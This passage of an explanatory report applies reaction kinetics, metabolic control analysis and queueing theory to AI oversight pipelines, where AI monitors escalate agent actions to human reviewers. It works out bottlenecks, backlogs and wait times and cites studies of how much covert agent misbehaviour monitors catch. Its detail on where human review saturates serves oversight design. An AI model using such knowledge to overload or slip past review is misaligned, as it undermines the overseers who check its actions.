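The last column shows how a chemist could measure this. Deuterium is a heavier form of hydrogen, and bonds to it usually break more slowly. Suppose the second step breaks a bond to hydrogen, and swapping in deuterium makes k₂ six times smaller. From the rate law, the whole reaction slows by a factor of CF₁ + 6CF₂. If the reaction slows nearly sixfold, the second step has nearly all the control. IUPAC counts this direct link to isotope experiments as an advantage of its definition. Chemists have used such experiments for decades, usually taking a large effect as a sign that the bond to the swapped atom breaks or forms in the rate-determining step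 (Mao and Campbell, 2020, *Kinetic Isotope Effects*).

The fixed equilibrium constant doesn't carry over to oversight pipelines. Suppose the second stage of a pipeline returns some of its cases to the first. The return rate, k₋₁, and the rate at which the second stage finishes cases, k₂D, both depend on that stage's reviewers. If they all work twice as fast, both rates double, so the share of cases they return stays the same, and so does v for a given amount of work waiting at the first stage. By IUPAC's definition the second step might have 99% of the control, even though changing the second stage's speed wouldn't affect v. An operator should define each coefficient by something they can change, such as the number of reviewers.

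### Each step's share of the time

For one-way first-order steps in series, the mean completion time is T = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/kₙ. Its sensitivity to step i is

−∂ ln T / ∂ ln kᵢ = (1/kᵢ) / Σ(1/kⱼ)

The minus sign is there because a faster step shortens the time. Each step's control over the completion time is its share of that time, and the shares add up to one. Two steps with rate constants of 1 and 10 per hour have shares of 0.91 and 0.09. Two steps with equal constants have shares of 0.5 each. Ten steps with equal constants have shares of 0.1 each, so no single step controls the time.

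The shares also give the effect of large changes. Making a step m times as fast removes (1 − 1/m) of its share of the total time, so even an infinitely fast second step in the example would save only 9%.

The same shares can describe control over a rate. Gorban and Radulescu, in *Dynamic and static limitation in multiscale reaction networks, revisited*, analyse a closed cycle, in which a fixed amount of material, b, goes round through n one-way steps. At steady state, every step runs at the rate

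w = b / Σ(1/kᵢ)

Each molecule takes Σ(1/kᵢ) on average to go round the cycle once, so a step's control over the cycle's rate equals its share of that time. A fixed number of agents in a pipeline with blocking checks would behave the same way if every stage were first-order, because each agent waits for clearance before it acts again.

In the invented pipeline with 20,000 actions a day, a case that went through all three stages took about 6.85 hours, 96% of it in the human stage. If human review had been a first-order step, doubling its speed would have cut the total by 48%. Doubling the number of people on the shift cut it by only about 9%, because most of the delay came from waiting overnight.

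### Degree of rate control

Researchers who study catalysts use a closely related measure called the *degree of rate control*. In *Degree of Rate Control*, Stegelmann, Andreasen and Campbell describe it as the first rigorous way to identify a rate-determining step. For a single step, it is the same derivative as IUPAC's control function. Stegelmann and colleagues extend it from steps to the energies of *states*. These include intermediates and *transition states*, which are the high-energy arrangements of atoms that molecules pass through between one intermediate and the next.

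*Analysis and Prediction of Reaction Kinetics Using the Degree of Rate Control* (2022) defines a state's degree of rate control as roughly the fractional increase in the net rate per small decrease in the state's free energy, with that decrease measured in units of RT (the gas constant times the temperature). Lowering a transition state's free energy reduces the forward and reverse energy barriers by the same amount. The forward and reverse rate constants therefore rise by the same factor, so the equilibrium constant stays fixed, as IUPAC requires.

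Lowering the energy of an intermediate usually slows the reaction, because molecules in that state then need more energy to react further. *The degree of rate control of catalyst-bound intermediates in catalytic reaction mechanisms* shows that, at steady state, this effect is proportional to the fraction of the catalyst's sites that the intermediate occupies. It also notes that usually only a few transition states have much control over the rate.

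In Gorban and Radulescu's cycle, the amount of material in front of step i is w/kᵢ. Its share of the total, b, is (1/kᵢ)/Σ(1/kⱼ), which is exactly the step's control coefficient. If 91% of the material is waiting in front of one step, that step has 91% of the control, so a chemist can find a step's control by measuring how much material is in front of it, without speeding up any step. For enzymes, Gorban and Radulescu cite a 1994 paper by Kholodenko, Westerhoff and Brown that similarly connects measurements of intermediates with measurements of steady rates.

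Heating a reaction gives another clue to which step controls its rate. A reaction's activation energy describes how strongly its rate responds to temperature. In *Connection between macroscopic kinetic measurables and the degree of rate control*, Jørgensen and Grönbeck (2017) found that the activation energy of a whole reaction is a sum over its steps, weighted by their degrees of rate control. If two one-way steps have degrees of rate control of 0.91 and 0.09 and activation energies of 80 and 40 kilojoules per mole, the whole reaction's apparent activation energy is about 76 kilojoules per mole.

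### Metabolic control analysis

Biochemists developed the same idea for *metabolic pathways*, the chains of enzyme reactions that cells use to break down food and build what they need. Kacser and Burns published their version in 1973, and Heinrich and Rapoport published theirs in *A Linear Steady-State Treatment of Enzymatic Chains* (1974). This work grew into the field of metabolic control analysis. Its central measure is the *flux control coefficient*, the percentage change in the steady flow through a pathway for each one percent change in one enzyme's activity.

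A low coefficient usually means that the pathway has cancelled most of the change. If an enzyme becomes more active, it depletes its substrate, so its rate falls back towards its original value.

The *summation theorem* states that the flux control coefficients of all the enzymes in a pathway add up to one. DBK Group's *Control coefficients and rate-limiting steps* gives a short proof:

1. Make every enzyme faster by the same small percentage, a.
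2. Production and consumption of each intermediate both rise by a, so the amounts of the intermediates don't change.
3. The flow through the pathway therefore rises by exactly a.
4. That rise is also the sum of the separate effects, which is a times the sum of the coefficients. The coefficients must add up to one.

The theorem allows a single enzyme to have full control, because one coefficient of 1 and nine of 0 add up to one. Some biologists still take it as proof that enzymes share control, and *Beyond Correlation*, a 2026 review, makes this mistake. Fantini (2026), in *Metabolic Structure*, correctly bases the case for sharing on experiments instead. One experiment that Fantini cites, by Groen and colleagues, measured oxygen use in rat liver mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy. The supply of fuel, the respiratory chain and the enzyme that makes the energy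 carrier ATP all had some control, and their shares differed markedly between resting and active mitochondria. In human red blood cells, Rapoport and colleagues found that no single enzyme controlled the breakdown of sugar under all conditions.

Control can also be concentrated in one enzyme and shift to another as the amount of substrate increases. *The promiscuous enzyme medium-chain 3-keto-acyl-CoA thiolase triggers a vicious cycle* calculates control coefficients for a pathway that breaks down fat. When the starting substrate is scarce, the first enzyme has a coefficient of 1 and the others have coefficients near zero. With much more substrate, the flow declines and the thiolase becomes the most important enzyme.

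An enzyme's maximum rate is a poor guide to how much it controls the flow through a pathway. In *Metabolic Regulation and Mathematical Models*, Heinrich, Rapoport and Rapoport (1977) note that aldolase and enolase, two enzymes in the breakdown of sugar, have rather low maximum rates but don't regulate the pathway. Enzymes that come after a practically irreversible step have no control over the flow, even if they are slow, unless they send some signal back. Heinrich and colleagues complain that experimenters often credited such enzymes with control without showing any feedback, and that modellers built complicated models to reach the "almost trivial result" that these enzymes have no control without it.

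The result applies to pipelines that check actions after agents take them. Cases flow one way and agents don't wait for the reviewers, so as long as every stage keeps up, the number of cases that leave depends only on how many arrive and what share each stage escalates. Speeding up a stage then shortens the delay without changing how many cases leave.

### Large changes, loops and budgets

Control coefficients describe small changes, but operators often make large ones. In a closed cycle with two equal steps, doubling either one raises the rate by a third. The two effects add up to 67%, but doubling both steps raises the rate by 100%. Bagheri-Chaichian, Hermisson and colleagues (2002), in *The control of phenotype*, object to the summation theorem partly because it fails for discrete changes such as mutations. They also argue that it fails in pathways with saturated enzymes or barriers to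 diffusion. The first objection is more a limit on the theorem's use than a flaw in it, because the proof concerns small changes. The limit still matters for a team of three reviewers, because the team can't grow by 1%.

Halving an enzyme's activity is also a large change, and it happens naturally when one of a person's two copies of a gene doesn't work. If a cycle has ten equal steps, halving the speed of one lengthens the total time by a tenth, so the rate falls by only 9%. Kacser and Burns argued in 1981 that this insensitivity explains why one working copy of a gene is usually enough. Grossniklaus, Madhusudhan and Nanjundiah replied in *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients* (1996) that the argument depends on the enzyme's kinetics, and that some nonlinear enzymes can have a lot of control over the rate.

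Coefficients can exceed one. Heinrich and colleagues consider a pathway in which one enzyme sends material forward and another sends some of it back. If 10 units a minute go forward and the second enzyme, which is saturated, returns 9, then 1 unit a minute leaves. A 1% increase in the forward enzyme adds 0.1 units a minute, all of which leave because the saturated enzyme can't return any more. Output rises by 10%, so the forward enzyme has a coefficient of 10. The return enzyme has a coefficient of −9, and the coefficients still sum to one.

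The coefficients also help in deciding how to divide a fixed resource among steps. *Control analysis of unbranched enzymatic chains in states of maximal activity* (1996) considers a cell that has a fixed total amount of enzyme to divide among the steps. When the flow is as large as possible, each enzyme's control coefficient is proportional to its amount. This is because an extra molecule must then increase the flow equally at any step, or else moving a molecule from one step to another would increase the flow.

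The same reasoning works for money, if the coefficients measure the response to spending. Suppose one stage gets 20% of the budget and has 60% of the control, while another gets 80% and has 40%. Moving 1% of the total budget to the first stage raises its funding by 5%, which raises the result by 3%. The second stage loses 1.25% of its funding, which lowers the result by 0.5%. The net gain is 2.5%.

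### Whether a single controlling step exists

Some chemists would abandon the idea of a single rate-controlling step. *The Rate-Determining Step is Dead. Long Live the Rate-Determining State!* (2011), by Kozuch and Martin, uses simple models to review the best-known definitions of the rate-determining step, finds drawbacks in all of them, and concludes that reactions have rate-determining states but no rate-determining steps. Gorban and Radulescu cite Northrop, who used isotope experiments to argue that the idea of a rate-limiting step is "outmoded".

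The case for analyzing states rather than steps is easiest to see with energies. Suppose that in A ⇌ B → C, A has an energy of 0 kJ/mol, the first transition state 60, B 20, and the second transition state 70. The barrier from A to the first transition state is 60 kJ/mol, and the barrier from B to the second is only 50. At room temperature, with everything else equal, the first step's forward rate constant is therefore about 56 times smaller than the second's.

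But by IUPAC's definition, the second step has 98% of the control. The barrier from B back to A is only 40, so B reverts to A about 56 times for each time it reacts onward. The overall rate depends on the full climb of 70 from A to the second transition state. Raising B's energy to 30 would make the climb to B 10 higher and the climb out of it 10 lower, so the total would stay the same.

Wagen (2022), in *The Rate-Determining Span*, calls this total climb the rate-determining span. It runs from the resting state, where most of the material sits, to the highest transition state. Here the resting state is in the first step and the highest transition state is in the second, so a chemist who studied only one step would miss one of the two states that set the rate.

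Gorban and Radulescu defend the idea of a limiting step, with qualifications. They point out that a rate-controlling step almost always exists under IUPAC's definition, because one of the control functions will almost always be the largest. People who talk about a limiting step usually expect one rate constant to matter far more than all the others put together. In a closed one-way cycle, this happens when the sum of k_min/kᵢ over the other steps is much less than one, where k_min is the smallest constant.

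Because of the sum, the slow step's share of the control also depends on how many other steps there are. If one step has a constant of 1 and one other step has a constant of 10, the slow step has 91% of the control. If ten other steps have constants of 10, it has only 50%, although it is still ten times slower than each of them.

Gorban and Radulescu argue that a single limiting step should be common, because rate constants in real reaction networks differ greatly. Their formula assumes that constants are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. If the scale covers twelve powers of ten, two constants differ by more than a factor of ten 84% of the time. If it covers two, the figure is 25%. The argument is about typical networks, so chemists can't use it to prove that a particular network has a limiting step.

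Even in a cycle with a clear limiting step, another step determines how quickly the cycle recovers from a disturbance. With constants of 1, 10 and 100 per hour, the first step has 90% of the control over the steady rate, and about 90% of the material is in front of it. After a disturbance, material has to return there through the other two steps, and the slower of these determines how long that takes. Gorban and Radulescu's rule gives a recovery time of 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes, and the exact solution gives 5.4 minutes. Someone who used the recovery time to estimate the limiting step's constant would overestimate it by a factor of about ten.

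In a one-way series, the single-step idea works when one step takes up nearly all the time, and the coefficients measure how close the series is to that condition. Improving the pipeline can end that condition. Suppose an operator has two first-order stages with rate constants of 1 and 10 per hour and keeps doubling the speed of the slower one. The first three doublings reduce that stage's share of the control from 91% to 83%, then 71%, then 56%. A fourth reduces it to 38%, so the other stage is now the one to improve.

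## Why a human review stage does not behave like a chemical step

These calculations treat every stage as first-order, so a stage with twice as many cases waiting finishes twice as many per hour. A team of reviewers can do that only while some of them are free. Once everyone is busy, extra cases wait, so the team has a maximum output, which a first-order step doesn't.

In an example pipeline, agents take 100,000 actions a day. Fifty instances of an AI monitor check the actions, spending 2 seconds on each, and escalate 1% of them to 20 human reviewers. Each reviewer works 6 hours a day and spends 6 minutes on a case. All checks happen after the action, so the agents never wait.

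### Translating the terms

| Chemistry | Oversight pipeline | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of an intermediate | Backlog, plus the cases someone is working on | It holds, since both are counts |
| Rate constant, k | 1 ÷ service time | When there are more cases than reviewers |
| Share of an intermediate that takes one of two paths | Escalation fraction | When the speed of one path changes |
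| Amount of enzyme, E₀ | Number of reviewers, c | When reviewers differ or get tired |
| Maximum rate, k₂E₀ | c ÷ service time | Outside working hours |

A reviewer who takes 6 minutes per case has a rate constant of 10 per hour, and a monitor that takes 2 seconds per case has a rate constant of 0.5 per second.

The escalation fraction matches chemistry less closely. Suppose an intermediate can turn into one product with a rate constant of 1 and into another with a rate constant of 99, so that 1% of it becomes the first product. Doubling the second rate constant cuts that share to about 0.5%, because the two paths compete for the same molecules. A monitor's two outcomes, escalating and clearing, don't compete in this way. A monitor that escalates 1% of actions still escalates 1% when it works twice as fast, so its operator can set the speed and the fraction separately.

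### Stages with unlimited servers

In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, a *server* is whoever or whatever does the work. Reviewers and monitor instances are both servers.

Szavits-Nossan and Grima (2024), in *Solving stochastic gene-expression models using queueing theory*, apply this theory to how cells make and break down RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genes. In the models they review, an RNA molecule can start breaking down as soon as the cell has made it, however many others there are. They treat breakdown as a stage with unlimited servers, where no molecule has to wait. They note that the word "queueing" implies a finite number of servers.

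If n cases are at such a stage and each takes an average time s, the stage finishes about n/s cases per unit of time, which is the first-order law with k = 1/s.

To match the law from moment to moment, the stage must also meet a condition on its service times: a case's chance of finishing in the next second can't depend on how long the work has already taken. Monitor checks probably don't meet this condition. If a batch of actions arrives at once and every check takes exactly 2 seconds, the monitors will have finished none of them after one second, while a first-order step with the same average time would have finished 39%. This matters much less in a steady flow, because the average number of cases at an unlimited-server stage is λ × s however the service times vary.

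The monitoring stage in the example behaves almost as if it had unlimited servers. Actions arrive at 1.16 per second and take 2 seconds each, so on average only 2.3 of the 50 monitors are busy, and one is almost always free when a new action arrives. It would take 25 actions per second to keep all 50 busy.

Activation probes, the first layer in OpenAI's system, behave even more like a chemical step because they reuse the working model's computations. The later automated layers need their own computing capacity and can run out of it, as METR found when its investigation kept reaching its token limit.

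Now suppose that cases flow at a constant rate into a chain of first-order steps. As with A → B → C, the amount at each step settles at the inflow divided by that step's rate constant. Take two steps with rate constants of 10 and 1 per hour:

- At 100 cases an hour, the steps hold 10 and 100 cases, and 100 cases an hour come out.
- At 1,000 cases an hour, they hold 100 and 1,000 cases, and 1,000 an hour come out.

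The average case takes 1.1 hours either way. The slower step holds most of the cases in the chain and causes most of the delay, but it never limits how many get through. So if every stage of a pipeline were first-order, the pipeline would have no bottleneck that capped throughput.

### A fixed team of reviewers

With c reviewers, only c cases can be in progress at once. If n cases are at the stage and each review takes an average time s, the stage finishes n/s cases per unit of time while n is below c. Once n reaches c, the rate stays at c/s, however large n gets.

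*Disentangling Dose and Radiation Quality Effects on Late DNA Damage Response* applies the same law to cells repairing damaged DNA, to test whether a limited repair capacity could explain why signs of damage can persist long after radiation. In its model, the number of unrepaired sites, U, falls at the rate k × min(U, C_max), where C_max is the number of sites the cell can repair at once.

Suppose 120 cases are waiting when the 20 reviewers start work, and no more arrive. A first-order stage with the same service time would start by clearing 1,200 cases an hour and have about one left after half an hour. The reviewers finish 200 an hour, so they would still have 20 left at that point.

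The closest chemical parallel to a human review stage is a saturated enzyme. *Bacterial degrons in synthetic circuits* describes proteins awaiting degradation as customers and the enzymes that degrade them as servers. It traces queueing theory to A. K. Erlang's 1909 work on telephone networks, which also had a limited number of servers. *Queueing theory model of pentose phosphate pathway* extends the idea to a network of metabolic reactions, where each reaction's products join the queue for the next.

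An enzyme's output approaches its maximum gradually as substrate is added, because a free enzyme molecule first has to meet a substrate molecule. A reviewer can open the next case at once, so the review stage's output rises in a straight line as more cases arrive, until every reviewer has a case, and then stops rising.

### Utilization and the growing backlog

*Utilization*, ρ, is the work arriving at a stage divided by the work it can do:

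ρ = λs/c

The reviewers in the example receive 1,000 cases a day, which is 100 hours of work. The team has 120 hours, so its utilization is 0.83. On average, about 17 of the 20 reviewers are busy during working hours.

At 1.3% escalated, 1,300 cases arrive a day, which is 130 hours of work and a utilization of 1.08. A first-order stage would keep up, with an average of 21.7 cases in progress instead of the 16.7 at 1%. But the team has only 20 people, so it finishes 1,200 cases a day and the backlog grows by 100 a day.

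The steady-state approximation doesn't apply here because setting the backlog's rate of change to zero gives 1,300 = 1,200, which has no solution. The size of the backlog depends on how long the overload has lasted. After 30 days it is 3,000 cases, or two and a half days of work for the whole team. After a year it is 36,500 cases, and a new case waits about a month if reviewers take cases in order.

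*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to simulate teams of developers and AI agents. The backlog after each work period is the old backlog plus new escalations, minus those that people have resolved, with a minimum of zero. The simulated agents also escalate more often as the project accumulates technical debt, which is shortcuts in the code that will need fixing later. A team that starts with spare capacity can therefore lose it without taking on more work.

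In *SARC*, a framework for building legal and other rules into the software that runs agents, Besanson (2026) states that if escalations arrive at random and ρ is 1 or more, the expected wait for human review grows without limit. Besanson concludes that whoever writes the escalation rule can't set it without considering staffing. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson reads this to mean that a reviewer must be available in time.

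That conclusion is sound, but one of Besanson's remedies for an overloaded queue, tightening the escalation rule, would make the overload worse. By Besanson's own account, a tighter rule raises the rate of escalations. The other remedies, such as hiring reviewers, blocking some kinds of action outright, and refusing any action that nobody can review in time, do reduce the load or add capacity.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system should add reviewers, pause low-priority agents or introduce delays. Adding reviewers raises capacity, and pausing agents reduces arrivals. Delays help only if they slow the agents down, because holding cases for an hour before review just moves the backlog elsewhere.

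*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when most actions are harmless, even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the people reviewing alarms. In the example, a false-positive rate of 1.2% would use up the team's capacity, leaving no time for alarms about real harm.

Real incidents can also produce many alarms at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical incident that raises 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review 50 a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks. The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic, whose staff review about that many transcripts a week, but their capacity may be far higher. If it is, the 100-week estimate is much too pessimistic. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this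 would be enough in a severe incident.

### The capacity rule

Besanson's condition applies to one stage at a time. To compare stages, express each one's load per action entering the pipeline. This takes only arithmetic:

1. Count how many times an average action visits the stage. Every action visits the monitors once, and 1% go on to the reviewers, so an average action makes 0.01 visits to them.
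2. Multiply by the service time to get the work that each action creates at the stage.
3. Divide by the number of servers, since they share the work.

The result is the stage's demand per action:

demand = visits × service time ÷ servers

A stage that works for only a fraction of the day has an adjusted demand equal to its demand divided by that fraction. The stage with the largest adjusted demand caps the pipeline's daily throughput at one day divided by that adjusted demand.

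| | Monitors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per action | 1 | 0.01 |
| Service time | 2 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Servers | 50 | 20 |
| Demand per action | 0.04 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Share of the day worked | 100% | 25% |
| Adjusted demand | 0.04 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| Most actions per day | 2,160,000 | 120,000 |
| Utilization at 100,000 actions a day | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The reviewers cap the pipeline at 120,000 actions a day, although they see only one action in a hundred. A calculation that ignored the reviewers' working hours would put the cap at 480,000, and an operator who planned for that much traffic would see a backlog start to grow at a quarter of it.

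This is the same comparison as C/F, a stage's capacity divided by the share of actions that reach it. Counting visits also covers cases that go through a stage more than once, for example when a reviewer sends one back for another check.

The rule also shows that the reviewers have room for 200 more cases a day. If the monitors forwarded a random sample of the actions they hadn't flagged, to estimate how much harm they miss, the sample could be at most about 0.2% of those actions. In practice it would have to be smaller, because a team with no spare capacity would fall behind on busy days.

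Reviewing all 100,000 actions would take people 10,000 hours a day, the work of about 1,670 reviewers, which is far out of reach. It also might not catch more harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment on covert misbehaviour in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than blanket oversight at the same 1% false-positive rate. When human time is limited, reviewing every action leaves very little time for each one.

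Which stage is the bottleneck depends heavily on the escalation fraction:

- At 1%, the reviewers cap the pipeline at 120,000 actions a day.
- At 0.1%, they still cap it, but at 1.2 million.
- Below about 0.056%, they could handle more than 2.16 million, so the monitors become the limit.

OpenAI's fraction in March, at most about 0.01% of coding runs, was well below that last figure. If the example pipeline escalated 0.01% of actions, its reviewers could support 12 million actions a day, and adding more reviewers would not increase throughput. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's figure counts runs, each of which can contain many actions and may take longer to review than a single action.

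Automated filtering can keep most flagged transcripts from reaching human reviewers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. If each took 6 minutes to read and each person read for 30 hours a week, reading them all would take about 330 reviewers. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, and people review about 50, or 0.05% of them.

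### Why speeding up another stage adds no throughput

Doubling the number of monitors to 100 would raise the monitors' cap to 4.3 million actions a day, but the reviewers' cap and the pipeline's would both stay at 120,000. If the reviewers were already overloaded, faster monitors would only deliver cases to the backlog a second or so earlier.

The reviewers' control coefficient over the cap is 1 and the monitors' is 0, because the cap depends only on the largest demand.

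Amdahl's law, from parallel computing, describes a related limit. If a share p of a job can run N times faster and the rest can't, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

Even if N is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Pistillo and colleagues report an Anthropic figure that about 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for a person. Sessions would run five times faster if people responded instantly, but only 1.25 times faster if Claude did its own work instantly, because that would remove only the other 20%.

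Pistillo and colleagues use this law to explain why companies keep handing more work to AI. If AI did its share of a job instantly, cutting the human share from 50% to 40% would raise the maximum speed-up from 2 to 2.5, while cutting it from 20% to 10% would raise it from 5 to 10. Each cut of the same size multiplies the speed-up by more than the last, so the pressure to remove people is strongest when they do little of the work.

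Amdahl's law concerns the time to finish one job, and speeding up one stage can help a running pipeline even less. Suppose the monitors first checked all 100,000 actions in one batch, and the reviewers then read the 1,000 escalated cases. The monitors would need about 67 minutes and the reviewers 5 hours, so instant monitors would cut the total time by 18%. In a running pipeline, both stages work at the same time on different cases, so instant monitors would not increase throughput, because the slower reviewers would still limit it.

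Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a similar model of the human effort needed to direct and check AI work. A task consists of E small decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also spend time checking the output (c_v per decision), correcting errors (c_c) and dividing the task into pieces (c_d). The total human effort is

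H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Liang compares ν to the part of a job that can't be sped up in Amdahl's law. More capable agents shrink the sum in brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort.

In the example pipeline, people only check, so c_v is the only term. Each action takes on average 1% of 6 minutes, or 3.6 seconds, of human time. At that rate, the team's 120 hours a day cover 120,000 actions, the same cap as before. The cap depends on the monitors' accuracy, which affects how many cases they escalate, but not on their speed.

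Liang also simulated the model. In tasks of 5,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, human effort was 0.84 units per decision with a moderately capable agent and 0.36 with a better one that corrected many of its own errors. In both cases, effort grew in proportion to the size of the task. The simulation uses the model's assumptions, which Liang acknowledges practically guarantee this proportional growth, so the result isn't evidence that real work behaves the same way.

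The five assumptions are that decisions are roughly independent, that each is either novel or routine, that checking work requires inspecting it, that people know what they want in advance, and that the agent doesn't learn during the task. Relaxing the division into novel and routine changes little, because if each decision has a fixed chance of needing a person, human effort still grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If people work out what they want only as they see results, they have to be involved even more.

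The assumption that cases are independent is more doubtful in oversight. If a software update causes the monitors to raise 400 copies of the same false alarm, one reviewer might dismiss them all with a single decision, which would take 6 minutes instead of 40 hours. The assumption that people must inspect the output can also fail. If a program can verify a result automatically, people don't have to look at the output, however much of it there is.

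Learning could make the biggest difference, and Liang considers it the most likely way for the model to fail. Suppose the monitors learned from every ruling, so that the t-th action had a 1/t chance of needing human review. The first 100,000 actions would produce only about 12 escalations, and the next 100,000 would add fewer than one, so human effort would barely grow with traffic. But new models and new kinds of tasks would keep producing unfamiliar cases, so the escalation fraction probably wouldn't keep falling at that rate.

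A company can also stop human effort from growing by having people review a fixed number of cases. If Anthropic's staff kept reviewing 50 transcripts a week while traffic doubled, the share of activity they saw would halve. Human review would not limit the pipeline's throughput, but only because people had left more of the checking to AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts the same problem in software development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it: human review will become the bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing a line took as long as before, an engineer who spent more than an eighth of the day on review in 2024 would now need more than the whole day. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. It has added an automated Claude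 reviewer that reads every proposed change, but this raises the cap on throughput only if it reduces the time people spend on each change or the number of changes they read.

Slowing the monitors down can increase the pipeline's throughput if they then escalate fewer actions to the reviewers. Suppose each check took 20 seconds instead of 2, and the extra work halved the fraction of actions they escalate, from 1% to 0.5%. The monitors' cap would fall to 216,000 actions a day, and the reviewers' cap would rise from 120,000 to 240,000. The pipeline's cap is the lower of the two, so it would rise by 80%, from 120,000 to 216,000. This is an improvement only if the cases the monitors stop escalating are false alarms.

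## Waiting time, variability and how long a queue takes to settle

The reviewers in the example pipeline can finish 1,200 cases a day and receive 1,000, so they keep up. Some cases still wait, because cases arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer to review than others. If a case reached a lone reviewer every seven minutes and each took exactly six, no case would wait. But if three arrive at once after a quiet half-hour, two have to wait, and the reviewer couldn't have used the idle time to start on them.

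### Little's law

The average backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, W:

backlog = λ × W

This is Little's law. One way to see why it holds is to imagine charging each case a dollar for every hour it waits. The average income per hour, in dollars, equals the average number of cases waiting. It also equals λ × W, because λ cases arrive per hour and each pays W dollars on average. The argument works however irregular the arrivals are and whatever order reviewers take the cases in, as long as the backlog doesn't keep growing.

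An operator can therefore find the average wait without timing individual cases. If 10 cases arrive per hour and the backlog averages 30, the average wait is three hours.

### The wait for one reviewer

Suppose cases arrive at random, so that the chance of an arrival in the next minute is always the same. Suppose also that service times are *exponential*, meaning that, as with molecules in a first-order step, the chance of finishing in the next minute doesn't depend on the time already taken. Write s for the average service time and μ for the service rate, 1/s. The mean wait then takes three steps to derive:

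1. A new case finds N cases at the stage on average, including any under review. Each needs another s on average, even the one the reviewer has already started, so W = N × s.
2. Each case spends W + s at the stage, so by Little's law N = λ(W + s).
3. Since λs is the utilization, ρ, combining these gives W = ρ(W + s).

Solving for W gives

W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

For a reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour, the mean wait is 6 minutes when 5 cases arrive an hour (a utilization of 0.5), 54 minutes when 9 arrive (0.9) and 1.9 hours when 9.5 arrive (0.95). Near capacity, an increase of only half a case an hour more than doubles the wait.

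The textbook chapter *Steady-State Behavior of the M/M/1 Model* gives an equivalent formula and uses a hairdresser as its example. Haircuts take 20 minutes on average and two customers arrive per hour. The chair is empty a third of the time, but the formula gives an average wait of 40 minutes.

### Variability

Real service times are rarely exponential. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula drops that assumption but keeps random arrivals. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, split it into three factors, for load, variability and service time:

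W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 if service times are exponential, so cases wait half as long in the first situation as in the second.

The variability factor comes from the time left on the review in progress when a new case arrives. Suppose half of all reviews take 2 minutes and half take 10. A new case that finds the reviewer busy has a five in six chance of arriving during a 10-minute review, because those reviews fill five-sixths of the reviewer's working time. The review in progress therefore has 4.3 minutes left on average, compared with 3 minutes if every review took 6.

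Public data on how long reviews take is scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of 6 minutes with a moderate spread, and acknowledges having no public source for this. That spread gives a c² of 0.43, which would make waits 28% shorter than they would be if service times were exponential with the same mean.

Security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks, have a wider range of handling times. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports operators' estimates that first-level analysts spend about 10 minutes on a ticket and second-level analysts up to 2 hours. If one analyst did both jobs and half the tickets needed the extra two hours, c² would be 0.73. If only a tenth did, c² would be 2.7, because long cases add the most variability relative to the mean when they are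 rare.

This matters for tools that speed up typical reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI assistance can reduce the average time per task and still lengthen the queue, if it leaves a few tasks that take very long. (In their model, the long tasks come from errors that return as rework.) The Pollaczek-Khinchine wait is proportional to

λ × (average squared service time)/(1 − ρ)

Suppose review times are exponentially distributed with an average of 6 minutes, and a new tool changes them to 2 minutes in 95% of cases and an hour in the other 5%. The average falls to 4.9 minutes, but the average squared time rises by a factor of 2.6. At 5 cases an hour, the mean wait rises from 6 minutes to 13. At 9 cases an hour, it falls slightly, from 54 minutes to 52, because the tool raises the reviewer's spare capacity from 10% to 26.5%. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a nearly overloaded team can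 tolerate more variability for the same saving in average time.

Arrivals can be irregular too. Kingman's approximation replaces the 1 in the variability factor with cₐ², which measures the variability of the gaps between arrivals in the same way:

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + c²)/2 × s

Random arrivals have a cₐ² of 1. If escalations come in bursts and cₐ² is 4, the 54-minute wait becomes 2 hours and 15 minutes.

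The approximation is most accurate at high utilization. Kingman also proved an upper limit on the wait in 1962, which *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1 − ρ) scaling* (2017) extends to teams. For the lone reviewer at a utilization of 0.9, the limit is 60 minutes and the exact wait is 54. At 0.5, the limit is 15 minutes and the exact wait is 6.

### Teams and pooling

When c reviewers share one queue, a new case waits only if all of them are busy. For random arrivals and exponential service times, the Erlang C formula gives the probability of this. With a = λs, the average number of busy reviewers, and

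X = (aᶜ/c!)/(1 − ρ)

the probability is

P = X/(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X)

and the mean wait is

W = P × s/(c(1 − ρ))

Besanson uses this formula for people who rule on escalated agent actions. In the example pipeline, suppose for now that all 1,000 daily cases arrive at random during the six hours when the 20 reviewers work. The table compares three ways to organise the reviewers, each with a utilization of 0.83.

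| Arrangement | Cases that wait | Mean wait |
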